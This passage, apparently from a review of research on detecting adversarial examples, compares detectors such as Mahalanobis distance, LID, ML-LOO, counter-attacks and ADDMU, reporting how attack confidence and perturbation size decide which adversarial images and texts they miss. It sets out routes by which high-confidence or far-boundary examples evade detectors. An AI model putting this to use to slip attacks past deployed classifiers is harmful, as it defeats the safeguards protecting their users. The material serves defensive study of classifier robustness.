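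The paper also reports coverage, which is the share of the logit range above the detection threshold. It ranges from 26% on MNIST to 89% for one ImageNet network. The paper describes coverage as an approximate proportion of adversarial examples detected, but it is not a detection rate. If the strongest attack reaches a logit of 100 and the threshold is 26, coverage is 74%, yet an attacker who always stops at 20 is never detected.

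### Mahalanobis distance, attack by attack

The Mahalanobis detector uses many features at once, like the more successful detector in the two-feature example. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, introduced it. For a given layer, they calculate the average activations μ of each class and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the activations vary within classes and how they vary together. A new image with activations f then gets the score

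(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

for the class whose mean is nearest. The covariance matrix makes a deviation count for more if natural images rarely vary in that direction. If the features are independent and have a standard deviation of 1, the formula reduces to the squared distance in the two-feature example.

The full detector computes this score at several layers. Before scoring the image, it changes the pixels slightly to bring the image closer to the nearest class, because this often separates natural from abnormal inputs more clearly. A logistic regression then weights the scores from each layer. Lee and colleagues fitted the weights on labelled natural, noisy and adversarial images from a tenth of the test set and kept the rest for evaluation. In most tests, they fitted the weights using the same attack they later tested the detector on, but in others they used FGSM alone.

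| Classifier and attack used to fit the weights | FGSM | BIM | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 ResNet, same attack | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.916 | 0.958 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet, FGSM only | 0.999 | 0.989 | 0.781 | 0.939 |
| CIFAR-10 DenseNet, same attack | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.834 | 0.873 |
| CIFAR-100 ResNet, same attack | 0.998 | 0.969 | 0.853 | 0.918 |

The Mahalanobis detector's AUC is nearly perfect for FGSM and BIM but lower for DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, which usually stop near the boundary. Local intrinsic dimensionality, an older score based on distances to neighbouring images, showed the same gap. Most of the Mahalanobis AUCs for DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner are still well above 0.5. On these small images, combining many activations was enough to separate most near-boundary errors from natural images. However, the version that Yang and colleagues retrained missed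 nearly all of these errors at a 1% false positive rate.

Lee and colleagues list the average L-infinity distance for each attack but not the margins. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet, the distance was 0.25 for FGSM, 0.26 for BIM, 0.36 for DeepFool and 0.08 for Carlini–Wagner. DeepFool, the hardest attack to detect, made the largest changes by this measure. But FGSM changes nearly every pixel value by the full amount, while DeepFool can change a few values a lot and most of them very little. We therefore can't tell from these figures whether DeepFool's images were hard to detect because of their low confidence or because of a small overall change.

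### Small perturbations as the alternative explanation

A detector that reads only pixels has no information about the classifier's margin, so if it misses low-confidence examples, the cause must be the size or pattern of the perturbation. Stopping an attack at the decision boundary affects such a detector only because the perturbation is usually smaller. A detector that reads activations might also respond to the margin, since the logits are computed from those activations.

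Chen, Chen and colleagues (2021) found in *Adversarial Examples Detection beyond Image Space* that perturbation size and confidence rose together on ImageNet. They compared PGD with DDN, an attack that searches for very small perturbations and produces low-confidence errors. One detector they tested, SRM, is adapted from methods for finding messages hidden in images and detects only pixel artifacts. It classified 99.7% of images correctly against PGD and 65.6% against DDN, where guessing would give about 50%. The Mahalanobis detector classified 99.6% correctly against PGD and 68.5% against DDN.

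Chen and colleagues' results for EAD, the Carlini–Wagner variant that favours changing few pixels, help to show whether low confidence or small perturbations better explain the misses. They describe EAD's perturbations as slight but its confidence as "not quite low". If low confidence were the main reason, detectors should have done clearly better on EAD than on DDN. SRM's accuracy rose to 74.8%, but the Mahalanobis detector's stayed at 68.7%, close to its 68.9% on the Carlini–Wagner attack with kappa at 1. Small perturbations explain the Mahalanobis detector's nearly equal results better than confidence does, although the attacks also differ in which pixels they change.

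Yang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that confidence affects detection, because they kept the same attack and changed only its kappa setting, from 0 to 50. But a larger kappa also changed the images more. The experiment therefore shows that the Mahalanobis detector misses images made with kappa at 0, but doesn't show whether confidence or the size of the change is responsible. Feinman and colleagues' CIFAR-10 result has the same limitation, because the version of BIM that went well past the boundary also made changes more than four times as large.

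### Recent detectors

Most of these results are from 2017 to 2021 and involve older classifiers, but the gap between attacks has persisted in newer work. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (Krakover, Levi and colleagues, 2026) introduced A4D, a detector that needs neither the classifier nor any adversarial examples. It uses CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same space and places a picture close to a caption that fits it. A4D measures how close an image is to ten phrases, such as "An image with corrupted pixels". It combines the ten similarities into one score by projecting them onto the direction in which the similarities of 200 clean images vary most.

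The table gives AUCs for a Wide ResNet classifier. The wavelet detector estimates the amount of noise in the pixels, and the Mahalanobis detector was tuned separately for each attack.

| Detector | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A4D | 0.996 | 0.997 | 0.776 | 0.780 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.671 | 0.999 | 0.554 | 0.553 |
| Wavelet | 0.996 | 0.974 | 0.501 | 0.505 |

The wavelet detector was almost perfect against FGSM but no better than guessing against DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner. A4D did much better on those two attacks but still lost about a fifth of its AUC. The Mahalanobis detector also did poorly on FGSM, which isn't designed to stop at the boundary, so low confidence can't explain all of its weaknesses.

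Krakover and colleagues attribute the gap to the pattern of the perturbation. FGSM and PGD add something that looks like random noise, and CLIP is sensitive to noise. DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner concentrate their changes along the edges of objects, where the picture already varies sharply. The researchers confirmed this by measuring how closely the edges in each perturbation matched those in the image, and found a closer match for these two attacks. The size of the perturbation probably matters too. When they allowed an attack larger perturbations, the attacked images moved steadily further from the clean ones in CLIP's space. Because A4D does not use the classifier's output, the margin can affect its score only through the pixels.

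Detectors can also fail on these attacks because of how they estimate what is normal. *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026) describes a newer distance-based detector that did worse than the standard Mahalanobis method against Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool attacks on CIFAR-100. According to the paper, this happened because covariances are hard to estimate reliably when there are many features and classes.

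Other recent results show that a detector can do well on such attacks. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports AUCs above 0.90 on Carlini–Wagner images for a detector trained on labelled adversarial examples. The detector remained effective on that attack even when all its adversarial training images came from PGD. Its input is a profile of how vision-language models respond to an image, and this profile evidently retains some trace of the attack.

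In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) compare one layer of the network with another for the same image, whereas the Mahalanobis detector compares an image with the average of its class. They assume that an attack disturbs the activations sharply at a few layers and much less at the others. Using only natural images, they train small networks to reconstruct the activations of earlier layers from those of the last hidden layer. The reconstruction should fail if an attack has disturbed the usual relation between layers. The detector's score rises with the average reconstruction error and with how strongly the error is concentrated in a few layers. In principle, an unusual natural photograph can pass the test as long as the usual relation between layers holds.

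The reconstruction test can't examine the final layer, so Yun and colleagues added a test of the logits. They apply a few mild transformations to the image and measure how much the prediction changes relative to the change in the activations. They multiply the result by the entropy of the original prediction, a measure of its uncertainty, to give more weight to inputs near the decision boundary. With two classes, the entropy is 0.69 when the logits are equal and about 0.0005 when they differ by 10, so the weight is more than a thousand times larger at the boundary.

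The combined detector puts both scores on a common scale using natural images, then squares and adds them. Because the scores are squared, an unusually low score counts as much as an unusually high one, so a prediction that is too certain can also raise the total. The reconstruction test checks for unusual features, while the logit test checks whether the prediction survives a small disturbance. An image just past the decision boundary is likely to fail the logit test even if its activations look normal.

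## Why detectors of unstable predictions catch those errors and miss confident ones

A detector can check whether a prediction is stable instead of looking for traces of an attack. It slightly disturbs the image or the classifier, for example by blurring the image or switching off some of the network's units, and flags the image if the prediction changes. An image that has only just crossed the decision boundary can easily cross back. A confident error has a large margin, so the same disturbance usually leaves its label unchanged.

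Kalita and Singh's inequality guarantees that a label stays the same if the margin is more than √2 times the distance the logits move. They used it to build a test for stable predictions. For each image in a natural sample, they found the largest distance that any of six mild disturbances moved the logits and multiplied it by √2. They then chose a cut-off that only about 5% of the results exceeded. A new image counts as stable, without being disturbed, if its margin is above the cut-off. On average, 23% of natural images passed, and in the worst of 84 runs only 0.3% of the images passed but still changed their label. For convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, just 1.2% of natural images had a large enough margin to pass. A sufficiently confident adversarial example would also pass, because the test uses only the margin.

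### Dropout and blurring

Feinman and colleagues combined their density score with a measure based on dropout, which switches off random units in the network. Carlini and Wagner tested the dropout measure alone. They ran each image through the network 30 times with different units switched off and added up the variances of the class probabilities across the runs. The total is zero if every run gives the same probabilities. With two classes, the total reaches their threshold of 0.02 when each probability has a standard deviation of 0.1.

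On MNIST, this method caught 96% of the images from FGSM and another simple attack, with a false positive rate below 1%. Against the Carlini–Wagner attack, it caught 75% on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner don't give the kappa setting or the false positive rate for these two results, so they can't be compared directly with catch rates at 1% false positives. Still, the density score failed against the same attack on CIFAR-10.

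The higher catch rate on CIFAR-10 surprised Carlini and Wagner. A likely reason is that switching off some units makes a slightly different network, and small changes to CIFAR-10 images that fool one network rarely fool another. Carlini and Wagner needed about four times the usual distortion to fool a different network on CIFAR-10, compared with about two and a half times on MNIST.

They also tested a blur that replaces each pixel with the average of the 3 × 3 block around it. Blurring stopped the classifier from mislabelling 80% of the low-confidence adversarial examples. High-confidence examples were harder to correct this way, but the attacker had to triple the distortion to make sure they stayed misclassified.

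The 80% figure is the share of errors that the blur removed. A detector based on the blur would flag any image whose label changed after blurring, so its false positives would be natural images whose labels changed. In Kalita and Singh's experiments, even a milder blur changed the labels of 9.1% of natural CIFAR-10 images.

### A second attack has a short way back

Random disturbances may push an image in any direction, but an attack pushes it toward the nearest boundary. Rottmann, Maag and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of Iterative Adversarial Attacks via Counter Attack*, therefore used the Carlini–Wagner attack as a detector. They attacked every incoming image and measured how far it had to move before its label changed. An already attacked image should be just across a boundary and need only a tiny change, while a natural image usually needs a larger one.

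Rottmann and colleagues prove that this works perfectly in the limit for the L2 version of the attack with kappa at 0. The argument has three steps:

1. Once an image is past the boundary, the attack's penalty is zero and only its distance from the original matters. The attack can reduce that distance by moving back towards the boundary, so a successful attack can only settle on the boundary itself.
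2. Suppose the first attack stops within a distance ε of the point where it would settle. If the second attack takes small enough steps and gives enough weight to changing the label, it never goes more than 3ε from that point.
3. As the first attack runs for longer, ε shrinks towards zero, and so does the distance the second attack has to travel. Natural images almost never lie exactly on a boundary, so their distances don't shrink. The AUC therefore approaches 1.

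The proof also needs some technical assumptions about the network, which Rottmann and colleagues could check only on a toy problem with two input numbers. On that problem, the detector perfectly separated attacked points from unattacked ones once the first attack had run long enough.

On real images, when the L2 attack was used both to alter images and to test them, the AUC was 0.991 on CIFAR-10 and 0.960 on ImageNet. At the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on CIFAR-10, the detector caught 96.1% of attacked images and flagged 3.8% of natural ones. The highest AUC, 0.9973, came from ImageNet images altered by an L-infinity attack and then tested with an L0 attack. Rottmann and colleagues report that earlier experiments with counter-attacks followed the same pattern. The counter-attacks caught Carlini–Wagner images much more reliably than images from weaker attacks, while detectors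 of unusual features usually do the opposite.

Rottmann and colleagues left higher values of kappa to future work, although they expected the attack's efficiency to remain noticeable. With kappa above 0, the first step of the proof fails because the attack continues past the boundary. Suppose the boundary is straight and 0.3 away from the original image. If the first attack moves the image 0.4, the second has to move it only 0.1 to cross back, so the distance still distinguishes it from the original. If the first attack moves it 0.6, the second has to move it 0.3, the same distance as from the original. A modest increase in confidence might therefore have little effect on detection, but a large one could prevent it.

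The second attack often restores the correct label too. In the CIFAR-10 test with L2 attacks, 99.94% of images returned to their original class, though only 73% did if the first attack had aimed for a particular label. Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026), in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, used this to repair images that another detector had flagged. They attacked each image again until its label changed, which restored the correct label for over 99% of Carlini–Wagner images on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The method also restored it for 91% to 99% of images from LocalSearch, an attack whose images tend to end up further from the boundary.

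An error can be easy to repair even if it is hard to detect. Morimoto and colleagues assume that every image they receive is adversarial, so their second attack can alter the image as much as needed to change the prediction. A detector has to decide whether that alteration is smaller than a natural image would need.

### How the logits shift under noise

A detector can also flag an image when a disturbance changes the logits but not the predicted label. In *The Odds are Odd* (2019), Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann add random noise to an image and measure how the gap between the predicted class's logit and each other class's logit changes. Noise tends to weaken an attack's effect, so the true class should gain on the wrong one. Natural images also shift under noise, so the detector compares each change with the mean and standard deviation of the changes in natural images for the same pair of classes.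 It flags the image if any class gains unusually much on the predicted class.

Suppose the classifier labels a picture of a cat "dog", with logits of 6 for "dog" and 4 for "cat". With noise added, the logits average 5.2 and 4.9. "Dog" still has the higher logit, but its lead has fallen from 2 to 0.3, a shift of 1.7. If the lead of "dog" over "cat" in natural dog pictures falls by 0.3 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4, this shift is 3.5 standard deviations above the mean. The detector would flag the picture, while a check for changed labels would miss it.

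Rottmann and colleagues compare published results on CIFAR-10 and list this detector's accuracy as 91.6% against the Carlini–Wagner attack and 96.1% against an L2 version of PGD, which usually produces more confident errors. The detector can therefore catch errors with large margins, but an attacker can evade it by making the image's logits resemble those of a natural image.

### Text examples pushed far from the boundary

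Attacks on text classifiers replace words or characters and usually stop as soon as the label changes. Yin, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ADDMU*, suspected that detectors were relying on this early stopping. They found that the examples a leading detector caught had a smaller gap between the classifier's top two probabilities than the examples it missed.

They therefore continued the attacks until the wrong label had a probability of at least 0.9, or 0.7 on one dataset. They chose these thresholds so that the average probability roughly matched that of natural texts. In one example, an attack changed "the Steelers still rock" to "the Steelers still trembles", and the classifier gave the wrong label with a probability of 0.57. Changing "still" to "again" as well raised this to 0.95. On a collection of film reviews, human raters gave the longer attacks an average score of 3.90 out of 5 for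 preserving meaning, compared with 3.96 for the ordinary ones.

Yin and colleagues call these far-boundary examples. With two classes, a probability of 0.9 corresponds to a margin of only about 2.2, so the classifier can be less confident in these examples than in the images that PGD or a large kappa produces.

Two of the detectors they tested judge a text by its internal features. RDE estimates how common similar features are among training texts of the predicted class. DIST, a baseline that Yin and colleagues designed, compares the text's distances to the nearest training texts in each class. Their own detector, ADDMU, measures instability in two ways:

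- **Model uncertainty:** It runs the text through the classifier ten times with dropout and calculates how much the class probabilities vary.
- **Data uncertainty:** It makes up to 100 copies of the text, hides random words in each, and calculates how much probability the copies give to labels other than the original prediction.

For each measure, ADDMU calculates the share of natural texts that score at least as high as the text being tested. It multiplies the two shares and flags the text if the product is small. If each share is 5%, the product is 0.0025. About 1.7% of natural texts would have a product that low if the two measures were independent.

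The table shows catch rates at a 10% false positive rate for ordinary and far-boundary versions of TextFooler, an attack that replaces words. The classifier is BERT, a language model. SST-2 and Yelp contain reviews, AG News contains news items, and SNLI contains pairs of sentences for which the classifier must decide whether one follows from the other. "Low top probability" flags the texts with the least confident predictions.

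| Detector | SST-2 | Yelp | AG News | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low top probability | 64% → 31% | 74% → 66% | 95% → 82% | 57% → 27% |
| RDE | 63% → 32% | 72% → 32% | 96% → 72% | 46% → 43% |
| DIST | 64% → 21% | 74% → 55% | 95% → 67% | 37% → 27% |
| ADDMU | 67% → 62% | 79% → 73% | 99% → 98% | 69% → 54% |

On far-boundary examples from SST-2, RDE caught 32% of the adversarial texts at the test's 10% false positive rate, while random flagging at that rate would catch 10%. Yin and colleagues say that RDE and DIST did worse than random guessing on far-boundary examples, but they are referring to the F1 score, which combines the catch rate with the share of alarms that are correct. RDE's F1 fell to 45, while a detector that flagged half of all texts at random would score 50, with a 50% false positive rate. At a 10% rate, random flagging would score only about 17.

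Across all the far-boundary tests, RDE and DIST had AUCs from 0.63 to 0.93, so both still did better than chance. The drop also depended on the attack. On Yelp, the far-boundary version of BAE, another word-replacing attack, was no harder for either detector to catch.

ADDMU lost much less on most tests, even though it measures instability and the examples were more confident. On SNLI, its data uncertainty measure alone caught 60% of the ordinary TextFooler examples but only 32% of the far-boundary ones, while its model uncertainty measure caught 65% and 60%, respectively. Yin and colleagues suggest that this task needs a more careful way of altering the text than hiding random words.

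Some of the missed texts may not have been adversarial, because an edit that changes a text's true label can make the model's new prediction correct. On SST-2, ADDMU did poorly against the ordinary BAE attack, which changed "a bright sheen" to "a bad sheen" in one review. People relabelled the altered reviews and judged that the sentiment had really changed in 60% of those ADDMU missed, compared with 14% of those it caught.

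### Low confidence as a sign of a small perturbation

The simplest way to find an easily changed prediction is to look at its margin. Chen and colleagues plotted the margins of 500 clean ImageNet images and of attacked ones. Images from DDN and EAD, which make very slight changes, tended to have smaller margins than the clean images. Chen and colleagues concluded that low confidence could reveal attacks that left too few traces in the pixels to detect.

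The margins of clean and attacked images still overlapped. Chen and colleagues trained a small network to detect attacks from the logits alone, and it classified 75.8% of images correctly against DDN and 60.6% against the Carlini–Wagner attack. Guessing would give about 50%. They had set kappa to 1 for the Carlini–Wagner attack, which corresponds to a top probability of 0.73 if two classes dominate, and classifiers are no more confident than that on many natural images. The attacks differ in other ways too, so the higher kappa may explain only part of the difference in accuracy.

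A second network did better by using each pixel's effect on the confidence. Chen and colleagues computed −log(p), where p is the probability of the predicted class, and then its gradient with respect to the pixels. The gradient shows where a small change to the image would alter the confidence most, so it measures how sensitive the prediction is to a disturbance without applying one. A detector that used only these gradients classified 91.1% of images correctly against DDN and 68.5% against Carlini–Wagner.

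### Does instability add anything to low confidence?

If unstable predictions are just those with small margins, there is little reason to disturb the image. Kalita and Singh tested this using six mild changes: a two-degree rotation, 10% more brightness, 10% more contrast, faint noise, a slight blur and JPEG compression. Their consistency score averages the share of changed copies that keep the original label with one minus the average change in the top probability. If five of six copies keep the label and the probability changes by 0.1 on average, the score is (0.83 + 0.90) / 2, or about 0.87.

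They first used the consistency score to separate correct predictions from ordinary mistakes on unattacked images. The top probability did better, with an average AUC of 0.876 compared with 0.819 for the consistency score across 16 combinations of network and dataset. The consistency score also took 8 to 15 times as long to compute. Among images with similar margins, the distance that the logits moved predicted mistakes with an AUC of only 0.515. On unattacked images, then, checking for instability was mostly a slower and less accurate way of measuring the margin.

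The results were very different when the task was to separate natural images from PGD images. The table gives the AUC at three L-infinity budgets, averaged over 14 CIFAR-10 networks.

| What counts as suspicious | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low top probability | 0.370 | 0.105 | 0.023 |
| Inconsistency under noise alone | 0.583 | 0.224 | 0.061 |
| Inconsistency under all six changes | 0.829 | 0.800 | 0.726 |
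| Movement of the last hidden layer's activations | 0.914 | 0.936 | 0.888 |

The noise results fit the idea that a confident error can withstand small changes to the image. At the two larger budgets, the attacked images were usually more stable under noise than natural images, so the AUC fell far below 0.5. Testing all six changes worked much better, although the AUC still fell as the budget grew.

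Kalita and Singh's explanation is that smoothing partly undoes the attack. A blur can remove the perturbation that created the large margin, while faint random noise leaves most of it in place. They found a similar effect on CIFAR-10-C, a public benchmark of corrupted CIFAR-10 images. On the images corrupted with noise, a score based on the blur alone separated correct from incorrect predictions with an AUC of 0.878, compared with 0.753 for the margin. A prediction can therefore be unstable either because it is close to the boundary or because the disturbance removes what caused the prediction.

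The activations of the last hidden layer gave the best results in the table. Like Roth and colleagues' logit shifts, they can change a lot while the label stays the same, so a score based on them is less likely to miss instability when the margin is large.

Unlike that study, Yin and colleagues' text experiments included an attack that stops at the boundary, the ordinary TextFooler attack. Against it, flagging low top probabilities gave an AUC of 0.880 on SST-2, compared with 0.888 for ADDMU. The gap was also about 0.01 on Yelp and AG News, and 0.06 on SNLI. Measuring instability helped more against the far-boundary version, which makes the top probability misleading. There, ADDMU's lead grew on all four datasets, to 0.06 on SST-2 and 0.12 on SNLI.

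### The score decides which errors are hard

Lu and colleagues found that the examples closest to the boundary were the hardest for SafetyNet to detect, while Yin and colleagues found that RDE and DIST were worse at detecting examples further away. Both findings can be right because the detectors compute different scores. An error is hard to detect if its score falls within the range of scores for natural inputs, which may include errors near the boundary, far from it, or both.

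We therefore can't predict what a detector will miss just from whether it measures unusual features or instability. RDE measures unusual features, as SafetyNet does, yet it missed more of the confident errors. RDE's score depends on how well a text fits the predicted class, and an attack that continues past the boundary can improve that fit, as in the two-feature example.

Feature squeezing is an exception. It simplifies an image, for instance by smoothing it or using fewer colours, and measures how much the prediction changes. When Chen and colleagues tested it on ImageNet, it classified 95.6% of images correctly against PGD, 69.6% against DDN and only 55.5% against Carlini–Wagner, although one might expect a test of instability to do best near the boundary.

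A possible reason is that feature squeezing measures how much the probabilities change. Suppose an image barely crosses the boundary, with a probability of 0.52 for the wrong class, and smoothing reduces this to 0.40. The label changes, but the probability falls by only 0.12. Natural images can easily change that much. In Kalita and Singh's tests on CIFAR-10, their average change was about 0.07. If smoothing removes a PGD perturbation, the wrong class's probability may fall from 0.99 to 0.05, a much larger change than most natural images show.

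The same smoothing filter could thus help catch either kind of error, depending on the detector's rule for flagging an image. A detector that compares labels would flag the first image, as well as any natural image whose label changes after smoothing. One that requires the probability to change by at least 0.5 would miss the first image and catch the PGD image.

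## How the confidence of the training attacks changes what a detector catches

Designers often build a detector by computing several features of each image in a collection labelled natural or adversarial, then fitting a second classifier to separate the two groups. The rule it learns for flagging images depends on which attacks produced the adversarial images and how far those attacks pushed them past the original classifier's decision boundary.

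The second classifier is often a logistic regression. It gives each feature a weight and adds them up:

score = w₀ + w₁ × feature 1 + w₂ × feature 2 + …

Training adjusts the weights until adversarial images tend to score high and natural ones low. If a feature's weight is positive, high values of that feature raise the score; if it is negative, low values do. Because each weight has only one sign, high and low values of the same feature can't both raise the score.

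Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, fitted a logistic regression to a single feature, the variation in a CIFAR-10 network's predictions when random units are switched off. Its AUC was 0.973 when it was trained and tested on BIM images that went well past the boundary, but 0.027 when it was trained on a one-step gradient attack and tested on the same kind of BIM images. The two figures add up to 1, so the second detector ranked the images in almost exactly the reverse order from the first. The one-step attack made predictions vary more than they do for natural images, while the BIM images were so far past the boundary that their predictions varied less.

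### Local intrinsic dimensionality

The feature that Ma and colleagues proposed instead was local intrinsic dimensionality, or LID. It estimates how many dimensions the data around a point seem to fill. Doubling the radius of a disc multiplies its area by four, and doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by eight. If data points are spread evenly, the number of neighbours within reach grows in the same way, so the growth rate reveals the dimension:

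dimension = ln(growth in number of neighbours) / ln(growth in radius)

If doubling the radius takes in eight times as many neighbours, the dimension is ln 8 / ln 2, or 3.

In practice, Ma and colleagues estimate LID from the distances to a point's k nearest neighbours. If r₁ is the distance to the nearest one and rₖ the distance to the furthest of the k, then

LID = −1 / (average of ln(rᵢ / rₖ) over the k neighbours)

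If k is 4 and the distances are 1, 2, 3 and 4, the logarithms of 1/4, 2/4, 3/4 and 4/4 are −1.39, −0.69, −0.29 and 0. Their average is −0.59, so the LID is about 1.7. If the distances are 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4, the average is −0.08 and the LID is about 12.5. Nearly equal distances give a higher estimate because a high-dimensional ball has most of its volume near its surface, so most neighbours in high dimensions are almost equally far away.

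Ma and colleagues expected adversarial examples to have a high LID. They assumed that natural images lie on surfaces with far fewer dimensions than the space of all possible images. An attack can change every pixel, so it usually pushes an image slightly off its surface. The image's neighbours then come from several surfaces, which together span more dimensions than any one of them. LID can therefore differ even when density does not. In an artificial example from Ma and colleagues, a normal and an adversarial point have the same density score and the same average distance to their neighbours, but LIDs of about 1.5 and 4.4, respectively.

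The detector compares an image's activations with those of 100 natural images, separately at each layer. This gives one LID value per layer, or 26 for the CIFAR-10 network, and a logistic regression combines them. The training set also contains images with random noise of the same size as the adversarial perturbations, labelled as harmless, so the detector can't succeed just by detecting that an image has been changed.

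On CIFAR-10, the detector's AUC was 0.989 against the Carlini–Wagner attack, compared with 0.938 for a detector that combined density with the dropout measure. Its AUC was 0.998 on BIM images well past the decision boundary, but only 0.825 when BIM stopped as soon as the label changed. Confidence alone cannot explain the difference between 0.825 and 0.989, because both BIM and Carlini–Wagner can stop near the boundary.

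MultiLID, a later variant of LID, keeps each neighbour's logarithm as a separate feature instead of averaging them. According to *Detecting Images Generated by Deep Diffusion Models using their Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2023), averaging mixes information from close and distant neighbours. With ten neighbours and eight layers, multiLID gives a classifier 80 features instead of LID's eight.

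### Confident examples pass the LID detector

Ma and colleagues trained and tested on Carlini–Wagner images with kappa at 0, and left attacks with other confidence levels to future work. Soon afterwards, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, tried high-confidence examples on the detector that Ma and colleagues had trained on the Carlini–Wagner attack, and on another that they trained themselves on FGSM images. Their attack targeted only the classifier.

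The attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 2% with an L-infinity distance of at most 0.015, or about 4/255. The LID detector flagged 3% of the attacked images and 2% of the unmodified test images. Athalye and colleagues asked whether a high LID is a basic property of adversarial examples or a by-product of certain attacks. Their test doesn't isolate the effect of confidence, because their attack also minimised the L-infinity distance, while the Carlini–Wagner attack used to make the training images minimised the L2 distance.

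The LID detector may have been responding largely to low confidence, which would explain why confidence could matter so much. On CIFAR-10, Ma and colleagues found that the LID of Carlini–Wagner images was easiest to tell from that of natural images at the softmax layer, where the activations are the class probabilities. At kappa = 0, the two most likely classes have almost equal probabilities, which is unusual for a natural image. A larger kappa would remove this sign of an attack.

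### Retraining on more confident attacks

Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, tested whether training on confident examples would fix the detector, which Athalye and colleagues had not done. They first trained a separate LID detector at each kappa and tested it at the same kappa. They then trained a single detector on a mixture of kappas of 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40, with five times as many adversarial images. The table gives the results on CIFAR-10 for the Carlini–Wagner attack.

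| Kappa in the test | AUC, trained at the same kappa | Caught | AUC, trained on the mixture | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.991 | 89.2% | 0.842 | 44.6% |
| 10 | 0.939 | 65.4% | 0.832 | 43.1% |
| 20 | 0.832 | 43.2% | 0.822 | 42.7% |
| 30 | 0.829 | 43.3% | 0.820 | 43.7% |
| 40 | 0.829 | 40.4% | 0.821 | 41.7% |

Training on the mixture halved the catch rate at kappa = 0 and barely changed it at kappa = 20 and above, so the mixed detector behaved like one trained only on confident examples. A detector trained only at kappa = 40 still caught just 40% of the examples at that setting, so confident examples were hard for LID to detect regardless of what else was in the training set.

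Lu, Chen and Yu don't report false positive rates, so some of the change in the catch rates could come from a different threshold. But the AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, fell from 0.991 to 0.842 at kappa = 0. The loss was more even on MNIST, where training on the mixture reduced the catch rate from 58.6% to 44.8% at kappa = 0 and from 48.9% to 39.2% at kappa = 40.

They also tested EAD, an attack that favours changing fewer pixels. Its search can find several successful images, so the attacker needs a rule for choosing one. On CIFAR-10 with kappa at 0, an LID detector trained on EAD images caught 64.7% of new ones when the attacker chose the image with the smallest L1 distance, and 42.9% when the attacker chose the smallest combination of L1 and L2. A detector trained and tested on Carlini–Wagner images caught 89.2%. All three sets of images were low-confidence, so LID's success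 at kappa = 0 depended partly on the attack's pattern of changes.

Lu, Chen and Yu also made images by attacking a different network from the one the detector protected. About 68% of the MNIST images made with EAD at kappa = 40 fooled the protected classifier and passed the detector, even though the detector had been trained on the same attack and kappa. At kappa = 0, the detector flagged only 1% of the Carlini–Wagner images on CIFAR-10, but this mattered little because the classifier still labelled 96% of them correctly.

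### How ML-LOO measures disagreement between pixels

Yang and colleagues designed ML-LOO to catch examples at both ends of the range. The method starts from leave-one-out attribution, which measures how much each pixel value contributes to a prediction:

attribution of pixel i = probability of the predicted class − its probability with pixel i blanked out

If blanking a pixel lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.88, that pixel's attribution is 0.02. The detector then measures the spread of the attributions across the image by their interquartile range, the gap between the lower and upper quartiles. On CIFAR-10, most images from the Carlini–Wagner attack had more widely spread attributions than natural images.

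Blanking a pixel can visibly change a low-confidence prediction but has almost no effect on a confident one, partly because of the softmax. With two classes, a change of 0.1 in the margin moves the top probability by about 0.025 when the margin is near zero, but by only about 0.000005 when it is near 10. Yang and colleagues found that the simple version of their detector failed when the attacks varied in confidence.

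ML-LOO, short for multi-layer leave-one-out, also measures attributions inside the network. It blanks out each pixel, records how the activation of a unit in an intermediate layer changes, and computes the interquartile range of those changes. A logistic regression combines the ranges from many units, which differ in scale. Yang and colleagues reason that a small perturbation moves an image away from its original layer by layer. The middle layers may therefore show signs of uncertainty even if the final prediction is confident.

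### Training on a mixture of confidence levels

To test this, Yang and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 ResNet with the Carlini–Wagner attack, drawing kappa for each image at random from the odd numbers from 1 to 29. They chose this range to give the adversarial images confidence levels similar to those of natural images. They trained the detectors on 1,000 such images and their originals, then tested them on new images with kappa at 0, at 50, and drawn as in training. The first detector in the table combines density with dropout, as Feinman and colleagues proposed. Each cell gives the AUC, then the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate.

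| Detector | Kappa = 0 | Mixture | Kappa = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density and dropout | 0.623 (1%) | 0.620 (4%) | 0.829 (52%) |
| LID | 0.445 (0%) | 0.649 (1%) | 0.816 (23%) |
| Mahalanobis | 0.641 (1%) | 0.640 (3%) | 0.966 (51%) |
| ML-LOO | 0.711 (12%) | 0.840 (25%) | 0.988 (87%) |

Every detector did much better at kappa = 50 than at kappa = 0. LID's AUC of 0.445 means it rated low-confidence examples as slightly less suspicious than natural images. ML-LOO was the best of the four in every column, but at a 1% false positive rate it still missed 88% of the low-confidence examples.

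Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with PGD. PGD has no kappa setting, so they varied the L-infinity budget. The training budgets ranged from 1/255 to 8/255. The low-confidence test used a budget of 0.005, or about 1.3/255, and the high-confidence test used 0.03, or about 7.7/255.

| Detector | Budget of 0.005 | Mixture | Budget of 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density and dropout | 0.606 (1%) | 0.753 (20%) | 0.834 (54%) |
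| LID | 0.578 (1%) | 0.812 (10%) | 0.935 (26%) |
| Mahalanobis | 0.578 (1%) | 0.813 (11%) | 0.962 (46%) |
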